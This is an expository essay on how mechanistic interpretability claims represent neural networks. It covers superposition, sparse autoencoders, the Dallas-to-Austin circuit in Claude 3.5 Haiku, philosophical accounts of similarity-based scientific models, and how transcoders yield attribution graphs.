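# How interpretability claims represent neural networks: by similarity or by hypothesis

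## What an interpretability claim says about a network

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that describes what happens inside trained neural networks to explain how they produce their outputs. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program does its task well. Understanding the training procedure is not enough to know what the trained network computes. Researchers try to explain this with claims such as "this unit responds to French text" or "the network works out that Dallas is in Texas before it names the state capital". An interpretability claim is any statement, diagram or model that describes what some part of a trained network does, and the network is the claim's target.

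Claims like these attach everyday words to long lists of numbers. Getting from the numbers to the words takes several steps, and a claim can fail at any of them.

### Activations, directions and neurons

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. Just as two numbers give a point on a sheet of paper, the several thousand numbers in an activation give a point in a space with several thousand dimensions, called the activation space. A direction in that space is a way of changing many of the numbers together in fixed proportions, such as raising one a little while lowering another a lot.

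Much of the field assumes that properties of the text, such as being in French or mentioning a dog, correspond to directions in the network's activation space. If so, the further an activation lies along the French direction, the more strongly the network represents the text as French, and pushing the activation that way should make the network act as though the text were French. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats this "linear representation hypothesis" as an approximation that works in some settings and has known counterexamples.

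Single neurons, the units whose outputs make up the list, are the easiest directions to inspect. If every neuron stood for one property, a researcher could read off the properties one neuron at a time, but many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

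The best-known explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes it as a layer of dimension *n* linearly representing many more than *n* features. A space with *n* dimensions can contain only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, so some feature directions must overlap, and reading one feature also picks up a little of the others that overlap with it. This interference is tolerable if most features are absent most of the time.

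The smallest case fits on one line. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, take a layer that holds a single number $h$ and has two properties to store. Each property has the value 1 when it is present and 0 when it is absent, and each is present independently with probability $p$. Let

$$h = f_1 - f_2.$$

A simple nonlinear read-out reports the first property when $h$ is positive and the second when $h$ is negative. It goes wrong only when both are present, because then they cancel and $h$ is zero, exactly as if neither were there. That happens with probability $p^2$, and the share of each property's variance that the read-out recovers is

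$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

When two properties share one dimension and each appears in one input out of a hundred, the read-out recovers about 99% of the variance. A linear read-out, which can only multiply $h$ by a constant and add another, recovers at most half, however rare the properties are. So a failed linear test does not show that the information is missing. Three properties fit into a plane in a similar way, along arrows 120 degrees apart. The read-out is exact when only one property is active, but when all three are equally active the arrows sum to zero, and no decoder can distinguish that state from one in which no property is active.

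In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues trained small networks that learned arrangements like this. It is harder to establish whether large language models do the same, and polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence than they seem. Shi and colleagues explain why with an example. If two properties are stored on two perpendicular neuron axes and the arrangement is rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both properties, even though the directions are still perpendicular and don't overlap.

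Bricken and colleagues showed another way a neuron can come to respond to several properties without superposition. Their example has one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive properties, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one property, the average prediction loss is about 0.8; if it fires for two, the loss is about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires for two. Barez and colleagues accordingly say that superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis.

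In late 2026, three papers also challenged the premise that neurons are too mixed to interpret. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main role. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to the output instead of what makes them fire, and finds that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) reports that most neurons have a single dominant role but that some are genuinely polysemantic.

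How far this goes is disputed. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) found that, across 23 open models, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a larger number of them, about twenty times as many in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest. Tigges and colleagues also concede that a neuron's status can depend on what one counts as a single concept. Anyone who names a part of a network faces the same choice.

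### How a sparse autoencoder produces features, and how people label them

If neurons are the wrong units, researchers need a way to find better ones. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much simpler network that learns to rebuild the activations of the first. It has a dictionary of directions $d_1, d_2, \ldots$, usually many more of them than the activation has numbers. Given an activation $x$, its encoder computes a strength $f_i \geq 0$ for each dictionary entry, and its decoder adds the entries up in those proportions:

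$$x \approx \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i,$$

where $b$ is a constant offset. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary to make the following loss small, averaged over a very large number of activations:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|.$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength the encoder assigns and so pushes most strengths to zero. The constant $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. Counting the active entries would measure sparsity more exactly, but as Barez and colleagues explain, the count has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so it can't guide training by small adjustments. The sum of strengths can, but the SAE could lower it without becoming any sparser by shrinking every strength and lengthening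 every dictionary direction to compensate. Researchers prevent this by fixing the length of each direction at one.

Bricken and colleagues applied this to a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. They trained SAEs on 8 billion activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries, and studied one with 4,096 entries in detail. Because they chose the dictionary's size, the number of entries is not a count of the properties that the network tracks.

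An SAE's loss contains no words or human concepts, and it does not depend on what the network goes on to do with the activation. The SAE's raw output is a set of numbered directions, and the labels come afterwards. To label entry number 2,071, for example, someone runs a large body of text through the network, collects the passages on which that entry is most active, looks for what they have in common and writes down a phrase such as "Texas" or "legal language". Another language model now often does the last two steps.

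A label written this way summarizes the inputs that activate an entry. According to Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) in *Position*, people want such a label to establish that the entry corresponds to the concept it names, but the usual evidence supports only the claim that the label predicts when the entry is active on text the label was not fitted to. The prediction can succeed even if the network does not use the entry. Bricken and colleagues set a higher standard for a useful decomposition. It should give an intelligible account of when each feature is active and a consistent account of that feature's downstream effects, and its features should together explain a significant portion of what the layer does.

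### A claim taken apart: Dallas, Texas, Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised that sentence or something close to it, or it might go through an intermediate step, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) concluded in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that the model takes the intermediate step, and that a shortcut operates alongside it.

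Lindsey and colleagues reached this conclusion using a replacement model, a more readable network that imitates parts of the original. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe it in a companion paper. The replacement model resembles an SAE, except that it learns to reproduce what the network's layers compute. Its dictionary has 30 million entries. For the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues traced which entries were active and how strongly each one promoted the others. They labelled the entries by looking at the texts that activated them, grouped related ones by hand, and drew a diagram in which "Dallas" leads to "Texas", and "Texas" together with "say a capital" leads to "say Austin".

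After fixing the labels and groups, they tested the diagram on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group and everything after it but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital. They also identified a group of California features from a matching prompt about Oakland. When they suppressed the Texas group on the Dallas prompt and switched on the California group, the model answered "Sacramento".

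In *ADAG* (2026), a similar experiment on a different model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, gave results in the same direction, using labels written by software. Steering a cluster labelled "Dallas Texas" left "Austin" with a probability of 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Steering one labelled "western state capitals" left "Austin" at 96.5%. Steering one labelled "capital city first token" made the model output "Texas" with a probability of 93.4%, as if the state had been computed but not its capital.

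So what does "Dallas activates a Texas feature, which leads to Austin" assert? At least five different things sit inside that sentence:

- The word "Texas" is a label, which a person or a program chose after reading some examples. Lindsey and colleagues call their labels "very rough interpretations".
- The box marked "Texas" in the diagram stands for a hand-made group of several dictionary entries.
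- Each dictionary entry belongs to the replacement model. It is a part of a network that the researchers trained, and Claude 3.5 Haiku would run just as well if nobody had built it.
- A direction in the activation space of Claude 3.5 Haiku is what the intervention acts on. This is the only item on the list that is inside the target.
- Texas, or the property of having to do with Texas, is out in the world and in the text that people write about it.

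Any two of these can fail to match. The label can describe an entry badly, the grouping can combine entries with different functions, and an entry can match nothing the original network uses. The Sacramento swap is good evidence that the directions matter, since the answer changed as the diagram predicted. It is weaker evidence that "Texas" is exactly the right label. If the Texas group also responded to Oklahoma, or to cowboys, the swap could well have produced the same answer.

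Shi and colleagues offer a scale for judging how well a claim like this is supported. The lowest level is the claim that an activation carries some information about a property. Higher levels are the claims that a decoder can read the property accurately, that a method has found the right direction, that a reconstruction can replace the activation without changing behaviour, and that intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway. The highest level is the claim that the account correctly predicts cases it was never fitted to. The Dallas result ranks high on this scale because it includes interventions and the prediction about Sacramento was new. However, it covers only one prompt and its close relatives, and Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

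### Two senses of "feature"

The sentence about Dallas uses the word "feature" for something inside a network, but many papers use it for something outside. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) defines a feature as "a human-interpretable input property that is encoded in LM activations". Under this definition, the feature would be Texas itself, or the fact that the text is about Texas. In contrast, Barez and colleagues describe a feature as "a geometric structure in the model's activation space". Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition* and were not confident in any of them.

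A single paper often uses "feature" in both senses. The philosopher Iwan Williams collected examples in the post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* One early and influential paper on circuits states that "features are connected by weights", which can only be true of parts of a network, but also describes neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", which are parts of dogs.

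Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, explain this confusion using a distinction that philosophers of mind routinely draw. A representation has a vehicle, the internal state that carries the information, and a content, the thing in the world that the information is about. On a road map, the blue line is the vehicle and the river is the content. It is clearest to use "feature" for the vehicle, "content" for the property it stands for, and "label" for the words people use to describe that content.

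The distinction between vehicles and contents matters because they raise different research questions. Whether a language model represents facts about places, or only which words tend to occur together, is a question about content. A question about vehicles is whether it does so with single neurons or with directions spread across many. It is easy to mistake an answer to one question for an answer to the other. In the example with two properties on one line, a researcher who tried only linear read-outs would get a poor score and might report that the network does not represent the property. The network does represent it, and the poor score reflects the form of the vehicle rather than a lack of content.

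Definitions can also settle questions that should be left open. Barez and colleagues define a feature as connected to a concept, so anything that counts as a feature is already meaningful. Joshi and colleagues define a feature as simply a subspace of the representation, and treat whether it means anything as a matter for further evidence. The second approach is safer when the question is whether the labels are right.

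### Two relations of representation

The word "represent" is similarly ambiguous. A direction in Claude 3.5 Haiku may represent Texas, and the diagram that Lindsey and colleagues drew represents Claude 3.5 Haiku. These relations can fail independently. If a badly trained network places Dallas in Oklahoma and answers "Oklahoma City", a diagram with an arrow from "Dallas" to "Oklahoma" would accurately represent a network that misrepresents the world, while one with an arrow from "Dallas" to "Texas" would get the geography right but the network wrong. Philosophers of mind mostly study how an inner state comes to be about something outside it. Philosophers of science more often study how a diagram or theory comes to be about its target, which is the relation between an interpretability claim and a network.

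One open question about that relation is whether the labels name real structure in the network or something the method put there. Bricken and colleagues raised it when they asked whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features, or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". They took an agnostic position but added that their results on similar features in different models suggest that features "have some existence beyond individual models".

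The other question is how an explanation represents a network and what would make that representation correct. On the similarity account, an explanation consists of a simpler system and the claim that the network is like it in stated respects and to stated degrees. On the hypothesis account, an explanation is a set of true or false sentences about the network. Lindsey and colleagues use the language of both accounts. They write that their replacement model "approximately reproduces" the original model's activations, and that their graphs "provide hypotheses about mechanisms" in the original.

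## Representing a network by similarity

The similarity account explains how, in science, people can learn about one thing by studying another, such as a set of equations or a cardboard structure. *How Models Are Used to Represent Reality* (Giere, 2004) starts from what scientists do and gives the basic relation as "S uses X to represent W for purposes P", where S is a scientist or group of scientists, W is a part of the world, and X is usually a model.

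One of his examples is a weight bouncing on a spring. The model is an ideal system in which the spring pulls back with a force exactly proportional to the displacement, $F = -kx$. A physicist can calculate the model's period, $2\pi\sqrt{m/k}$, where $m$ is the mass and $k$ is the stiffness of the spring. For a mass of 1 kilogram and a stiffness of 40 newtons per metre, the period is 0.99 seconds. The physicist makes a claim about a real spring only when asserting that a particular weight on a particular spring has a period close to the model's, say within 5%. If a stopwatch then shows 1.02 seconds, the assertion is true.

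In earlier work Giere called such an assertion a "theoretical hypothesis", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) describes as a statement that a model and its target are similar in relevant respects and to certain degrees. When James Watson used a tin and cardboard model to represent DNA, he meant that the two had a similar physical structure, not that DNA contains tin. The angles in the model only had to be close enough to support the conclusion that DNA is a double helix. The choice of model also depends on the purpose. Giere sees no conflict between modeling water as a continuous fluid, which works best for studying how it flows through a pipe, and modeling it as molecules, which is necessary for studying Brownian motion.

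Giere took his examples from physics and biology, so applying his account to interpretability claims extends it. The Dallas case fits the account well. The replacement model has the role of the ideal spring, and the theoretical hypothesis is that, on this prompt, its groups of entries influence one another roughly as the corresponding directions in Claude 3.5 Haiku do. Nobody claims that Claude 3.5 Haiku contains a dictionary of 30 million entries, just as Watson did not claim that DNA contains tin.

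A theoretical hypothesis is itself a true or false sentence, which raises the question of whether the similarity account is just the hypothesis account with a model attached. Giere concedes in a footnote that one can always redescribe the spring case as a test of whether a statement about the expected period is true. He prefers his own description but says he can't rule out the other one.

On both accounts, therefore, researchers assert sentences. The accounts differ on whether researchers represent the target with the model, which the sentence merely points to, or with the sentence itself. A rough test is how much a reader would learn from the sentence without the model. A reader without the replacement model would learn almost nothing from "Claude 3.5 Haiku handles this prompt roughly as the replacement model does", but would miss nothing in "This direction in Claude 3.5 Haiku stands for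 Texas", because that sentence states the whole claim.

### Weisberg's formula

Weisberg (2012), in *Getting Serious About Similarity*, complains that earlier defenders of the similarity account said little about what similarity depends on or how to evaluate a judgment of it. His own version builds on a psychological theory from Tversky's *Features of Similarity* (1977), in which people judge how alike two things are by matching their features. Shared features raise the judged similarity, and features that only one of them has lower it.

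Weisberg first has the scientist list the relevant features, called the feature set, which can range from "oscillates" to an exact number. Weisberg divides these features into attributes, which are a system's states and patterns, and mechanisms, which are the rules that take it from one state to the next. His main example is Thomas Schelling's model of racial segregation, in which two kinds of agent live on a grid. An agent moves to the nearest empty square if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. Agents placed at random end up in large segregated clusters. The clusters are attributes and the rule for moving is a mechanism. The model reproduces Philadelphia's pattern of segregated neighbourhoods, but the city's residents almost certainly don't all share one simple preference.

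Weisberg gives a version with six weights and then rewrites it as a ratio. With the weights attached, the similarity of a model $m$ to a target $t$ is

$$S(m,t)=\frac{\theta f(M_a\cap T_a)+\rho f(M_m\cap T_m)}{\theta f(M_a\cap T_a)+\rho f(M_m\cap T_m)+\alpha f(M_a-T_a)+\beta f(M_m-T_m)+\gamma f(T_a-M_a)+\delta f(T_m-M_m)}.$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $M_a$ and $M_m$ are the attributes and mechanisms on the list that the model has, and $T_a$ and $T_m$ are those that the target has.
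- The terms with $\cap$ cover the features that model and target share. They appear in both the numerator and the denominator.
- $M_a - T_a$ and $M_m - T_m$ are features that the model has and the target lacks, such as Schelling's perfectly regular grid.
- $T_a - M_a$ and $T_m - M_m$ are features of the target that the model leaves out.
- The function $f$ turns a set of features into a number. In the simplest case it counts them, but a scientist can make some features count for more than others.
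- The six Greek letters are weights, which set how much each kind of match or mismatch matters for the purpose at hand.

The score runs from 0, for nothing in common, to 1, for a perfect match on the listed features.

The weights depend on the scientist's aim. A scientist who wants a model with every feature of the target and nothing else needs all six terms. One who only wants to show that a phenomenon could arise in a certain way needs the model to reproduce the target's attributes, but can accept any plausible mechanism. Weisberg calls this how-possibly modelling and keeps only the terms for shared attributes and for attributes that the model adds. The small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* serve much the same purpose. They show how superposition could arise, whether or not it does in large language models.

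### Two models of a network that names capitals

Suppose a small network answers questions of the form "What is the capital of the state containing this city?" Researchers test it on ten cities. It gets nine right, but for Rockford, Illinois, it answers "Chicago" instead of "Springfield". Suppose the researchers also know that the network has one rule that maps the city to its state, another that maps the state to its capital, and a shortcut that maps the city directly to an answer.

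They compare the network with two models. The first is a two-step lookup, which finds the state and then the state's capital. It always gives the correct capital, so it disagrees with the network about Rockford. The second is a memorised table of each city and the network's answer. It reproduces all ten answers, including the mistake, but has only one of the network's three rules, the shortcut.

The feature set contains the answers, which are attributes, and the three rules, which are mechanisms. Each feature counts once in $f$. In the first calculation, all six weights are 1. In the second, the three mechanism weights ($\rho$, $\beta$ and $\delta$) are 5 and the other three are still 1.

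| | Two-step lookup | Memorised table |
|---|---|---|
| Answers shared with the network | 9 | 10 |
| Answers only the model gives | 1 | 0 |
| Answers only the network gives | 1 | 0 |
| Rules shared with the network | 2 | 1 |
| Rules only the model has | 0 | 0 |
| Rules only the network has | 1 | 2 |
| Similarity with equal weights | 11/14 = 0.79 | 11/13 = 0.85 |
| Similarity with mechanisms weighted 5 | 19/26 = 0.73 | 15/25 = 0.60 |

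With equal weights, the memorised table is more similar to the network than the two-step lookup is. The ranking flips once a rule counts for about 1.8 times as much as an answer, even though the network and the models stay the same.

The two sets of weights suit different jobs, so the choice between them is less arbitrary than it may look. The memorised table is the better choice for only predicting the network's answers for these ten cities, because it is never wrong about them. Predicting what happens when someone overwrites "Texas" with "California" inside the network requires the two-step lookup, because the memorised table has no state in it to overwrite.

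The scores also depend on the length of the feature list. Suppose the researchers test 100 cities instead of ten and find the same proportion of errors. The two-step lookup then scores 0.80 and the memorised table 0.91, even with mechanisms still weighted at 5, because the questions now outweigh the three rules. A researcher who reports one overall score for how well a model matches a network therefore decides how much mechanisms count, perhaps without noticing, by choosing how many prompts to run.

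Weisberg thinks that in the best cases, background theory sets the weights. When there is little theory to go on, he expects reasonable disagreement about them. He still thinks the question is partly empirical, because some weights serve a given aim better than others. Interpretability has little settled theory to set the weights.

The example also stipulates how the network works. In practice, researchers are still trying to find this out, so they can't fill in $T_m$ and calculate the score. The formula defines what it means for a model to match a network's mechanisms, but researchers need other evidence, mostly from interventions, to judge whether a given model matches them.

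### Goodman: everything resembles everything

The philosopher Nelson Goodman thought similarity was useless for serious theoretical work. In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), he called it "a pretender, an impostor, a quack".

He argues against three definitions of similarity based on shared properties. If two things are similar when they share at least one property, then everything is similar to everything, and calling two things similar is uninformative. If they must share all their properties, no two things are similar. Counting shared properties also fails, at least if a property is just the class of things that have it. In a universe of $n$ things, any two of them belong together to exactly $2^{n-2}$ classes, because each of the other $n-2$ things can be either in or out. This number is the same for every pair, so by this count Claude 3.5 Haiku has as much in common with its replacement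 model as with any other object.

Goodman argues that even if we count only the important properties, which ones are important shifts with every change of context and interest. At an airport check-in, a bystander, the pilot and the passengers would each group the bags differently, because the bystander may notice their shape and colour, the pilot cares about their weight, and the passengers care about their destination and owner.

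Giere and Weisberg can accept nearly all of this. Neither believes in similarity as such, and both require the scientist to say which respects matter. Once a researcher has listed the features, the $2^{n-2}$ classes no longer count. The researcher's interests affect which features are listed, but not whether the network and the model both answer "Austin". Giere likewise says that his account needs no objective measure of overall similarity, and that claims about features of the world remain as objective as they ever were. I think this is a good answer to the charge of emptiness.

 

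Goodman's more damaging argument is that once someone names the respect in which two things are similar, calling them "similar" adds nothing. To say that two bags are similar in weighing 20 kilos is just to say that they both weigh 20 kilos. Likewise, "the network is similar to a two-step lookup in that it finds the state first" just means "the network finds the state first". The shorter sentence describes the network without mentioning the lookup model, which fits the hypothesis account.

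A defender of similarity can reply that models and targets often have features that are close without being the same, as Watson's angles were close to those in DNA. The word "similar" is then useful, because there is no single shared property to name. Weisberg's formula handles such cases badly because it treats each feature as either shared or not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports this criticism from Wendy Parker, along with Donal Khosrowi's proposal that "sharing" a feature should sometimes mean having features that are sufficiently similar. That proposal fits the practice, but it defines similarity in terms of similarity. The problem arises for networks too, since a replacement model might give an activation of 3.9 when the original gives 4.1.

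The other reply is that people can run a model, unlike a sentence naming one shared property. A replacement model produces activations and outputs for prompts its makers never considered, and each of these suggests something about the original network that nobody had written down. This is a real advantage, although a defender of the hypothesis account can treat the model as a way to generate sentences to test.

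### Suárez: direction and error

Mauricio Suárez attacks a different target, the theory that one thing represents another because the two are similar. Suárez (2004), in *An Inferential Conception of Scientific Representation*, summarises five arguments against it. One of them, which Suárez, in *Scientific Representation* (2010), traces to Goodman, concerns direction:

1. If one thing is similar to another, the other is similar to it.
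2. An engineer's drawing of the Forth Rail Bridge represents the bridge, but the bridge does not represent the drawing.
3. So representing something can't be the same as being similar to it.

Tversky's work casts doubt on the first premise, that similarity is symmetric. His subjects judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China was to North Korea. Weisberg's formula also allows for such asymmetry. Suppose a researcher penalises a model for what it adds but not for what it leaves out, and keeps the other weights at 1. The memorised table then scores 1 as a model of the capitals network, because everything in the table is also in the network. The network scores only 0.85 as a model of the table, because it adds two rules.

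This doesn't rescue the theory, because everything is still perfectly similar to itself, and few things represent themselves. Two language models trained the same way from different random starting points may be alike in almost every respect that matters, yet neither represents the other until somebody uses one to study the other. Giere agrees that similarity alone doesn't make a model represent something, and says that the scientist does the representing. The user sets the direction of representation by picking one thing as the model and the other as the target.

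Suárez also argues that the simple similarity theory can't account for inaccurate representations. A caricature is still a picture of the person it distorts, and an inaccurate model of a system is still a model of that system. But if a model represents its target only when the two are similar in the relevant respects, a model that lacks those similarities doesn't represent the target at all. If somebody offered the diagram that runs from Dallas to Texas to Austin as an account of a network that had memorised the answer, the diagram would be wrong about that network, but under the theory it wouldn't represent the network.

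On Giere's account, a diagram misrepresents a network when the researcher's theoretical hypothesis, that the two are alike, is false. Suárez describes a related mistake, mistargeting, in which someone misidentifies what a representation is about, such as by reading a diagram of one version of a language model as a diagram of its successor. The user's choice of target also determines which version the diagram represents.

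The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that, once these replies are adopted, it is mainly the user's intentions that make something a representation. Similarity then only sets a standard of accuracy or distinguishes one style of representation from others. For interpretability, the standard of accuracy may be what matters, since researchers rarely argue over whether a diagram is about Claude 3.5 Haiku but often argue over whether it is right. Suárez himself accepts that similarity is one common means by which scientists reason from a model to its target, and he builds his own view around that reasoning.

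A traditional problem for the similarity view is also less serious for replacement models. The ideal spring is an abstract object with no location, so philosophers ask how it can share physical properties with a real spring. A replacement model and its target are both running programs, and a researcher can directly compare the lists of numbers they produce.

Astobiza challenges Suárez's arguments in *Neural representations*, using evidence from neuroscience and AI. But Astobiza is writing about how neural systems represent things, not how an explanation represents a neural system.

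### Rival measures pick out different mechanisms

Judging accuracy by similarity requires a way to measure similarity, and the choice of measure can change the result. Neuroscientists have faced this problem when using image-recognition networks as models of the brain's visual system. *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* (Grujičić, 2024) examines representational similarity analysis, one of the two methods they use most widely to compare networks with brains.

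Researchers show the same images to a person or animal and to a network, and record the pattern of activity that each image produces in a brain region and in a network layer. For each system, they calculate how different the patterns are for every pair of images and put these distances in a square table. They then measure how well the two tables agree. If the brain region and the layer both produce similar patterns for dogs and cats but very different ones for houses, they count as similar, even though one consists of cells and the other of numbers.

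The result depends on how the first stage measures the difference between two patterns. Many researchers use correlation distance, which is 1 minus the correlation between the patterns and ignores the overall strength of a response, comparing only its profile. Others use Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line distance, which is affected by strength. The two measures can rank the same pairs differently. Suppose that three units respond to a dog with (1, 2, 3), to a cat with (2, 4, 6) and to a house with (3, 2, 1). The cat pattern is the dog pattern doubled, so the correlation distance between them is 0, while the correlation distance from dog to house is 2, the largest possible. By Euclidean distance, the dog is nearer to the house (2.8) than to the cat (3.7).

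Grujičić describes a case in which the choice of distance measure affected the conclusion. Ramírez and colleagues recorded activity in the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds to faces, while people looked at faces turned to five different angles. One hypothesis was that each cell prefers a single view. The other was that cells respond alike to mirror-image views, such as faces turned 45 degrees to the left and to the right. The data favoured the single-view hypothesis under correlation distance but did not distinguish between the two under Euclidean distance.

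Grujičić uses cases like this to argue against treating the networks as explanations of how people recognise objects. A model explains a capacity by its mechanism only if the model's parts correspond to the parts of the target that produce the capacity. Correlation and Euclidean distance pick out different candidates for those parts, because only Euclidean distance treats the strength of the response as carrying information. Researchers mostly choose between the measures without testing which one matches what the brain uses. So a high similarity score does not establish which mechanism the network and the brain are supposed to share.

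Two systems can also match closely while representing different properties. Grujičić cites evidence that people rely mainly on shape to recognise objects, while many networks rely on texture. Objects with similar shapes often have similar textures, so the two systems can still produce matching tables of distances.

These studies use a network as a model of the brain, but both problems also arise when the network is the thing being modeled. An SAE's reconstruction error is a squared Euclidean distance, so it measures the size of an error but not how sensitive the network is to it. A replacement model could also represent the same inputs as similar while responding to a different property of them than the network does.

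Researchers can test a similarity measure more easily in a trained network than in a brain. Grujičić suggests checking whether networks that score as similar on a measure also make similar mistakes, and calls direct intervention on the neural population the gold standard. Such intervention is hard in a brain, but in a trained network a researcher can double the length of an activation without changing its direction. If the network's answer changes, a measure that ignores length is missing something the network uses.

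Even successful intervention may not provide an explanation. In *Using deep neural networks and similarity metrics to predict and control brain responses*, Grujičić and Illari discuss two studies that did more than compare networks with brains. In one, Bashivan and colleagues used a network to design images that drove chosen sites in a monkey's visual cortex beyond their usual maximum activity. In the other, Sexton and Love fed brain recordings into a layer of a network, which could still do its task. Grujičić and Illari count both as progress in prediction and control, but not yet as explanation, because the results supported contradictory views about which parts of the system perform which operations.

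## Circuits read from replacement models and causal abstractions

Circuit tracing and causal abstraction both get closer to a network's mechanism than an overall similarity score does. In circuit tracing, the method behind the Dallas diagram, researchers study a trained substitute for the network and test their findings on the original. In causal abstraction, they write down a simple algorithm and check whether changing its variables has the same effects as changing the matching states of the network.

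### Training the substitute

Each layer of a language model has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes the information at each token separately. Both add their results to a running list of numbers for that token, called the residual stream, which supplies the input to later layers. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) kept the attention parts and trained a substitute for the MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder.

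Unlike an SAE, a transcoder receives what goes into an MLP and has to predict what comes out, so its entries stand in for steps of computation. In the cross-layer version, an entry takes its input at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the strengths of the entries at that layer are

$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^\ell\, x^\ell),$$

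where $W_{enc}^\ell$ is a learned matrix and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The transcoder's prediction of the MLP output $y^\ell$ adds up contributions from this layer and all earlier ones:

$$\hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

Training reduces the squared error $\|\hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell\|^2$, summed over layers, plus a sparsity penalty like the one for SAEs. The loss does not measure whether the transcoder reaches an output by the same steps as the original. Ameisen and colleagues point out that even a transcoder with no error on its training data might have learned a different function, which would give wrong outputs on unfamiliar inputs.

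The cross-layer design itself introduces a difference from the original model. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with a separate transcoder for each layer produces a seven-step chain of Copenhagen entries that activate one another. The cross-layer version collapses the chain into entries at the first layer. The result is much easier to read, but if Copenhagen and Denmark features in the original model reinforce each other from layer to layer, the collapsed version does not show this.

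### From the substitute to a graph

The replacement model is the original model with the transcoder's predictions in place of its MLP outputs. Ameisen and colleagues tested how well a replacement model imitates a small 18-layer language model, using a transcoder with 10 million entries. To leave out easy cases, they chose prompts on which the original predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of these prompts. The transcoder's reconstruction error was about 11.5% for this small model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

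A substitute that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer, so they build a local replacement model for each prompt. At every layer and token, they add back the gap between the real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction as a constant, called an error term. They also take the attention patterns and the factors that rescale activations from the original's run and hold them fixed. The local replacement model then reproduces the original's activations and outputs exactly on that prompt.

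The exact match between the local model and the original is no evidence that the transcoder is good. A transcoder with random weights would also match exactly, because the error terms would make up the difference. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to an approximation of a curve around one point, which agrees with the curve there and drifts away from it further out. Evidence about mechanisms has to come from how the local model and the original respond to interventions.

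An attribution graph is a diagram of the local replacement model. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active entries, the error terms and the candidate next tokens. With attention and rescaling fixed, the direct influence of a source entry $s$ on a target entry $t$ is a simple product,

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight of the connection. The arrows into an entry add up to its total input before the threshold. In an invented case, a Texas entry might receive 2.0 × 0.4 = 0.8 from a Dallas entry, 1.0 × 0.3 = 0.3 from an entry for the word "state", and 0.2 from an error term. Its total input is 1.3, and Dallas accounts for most of it.

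Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Ameisen and colleagues therefore remove the nodes that influence the output least, then group the remaining nodes by hand. By default, the removal step cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.

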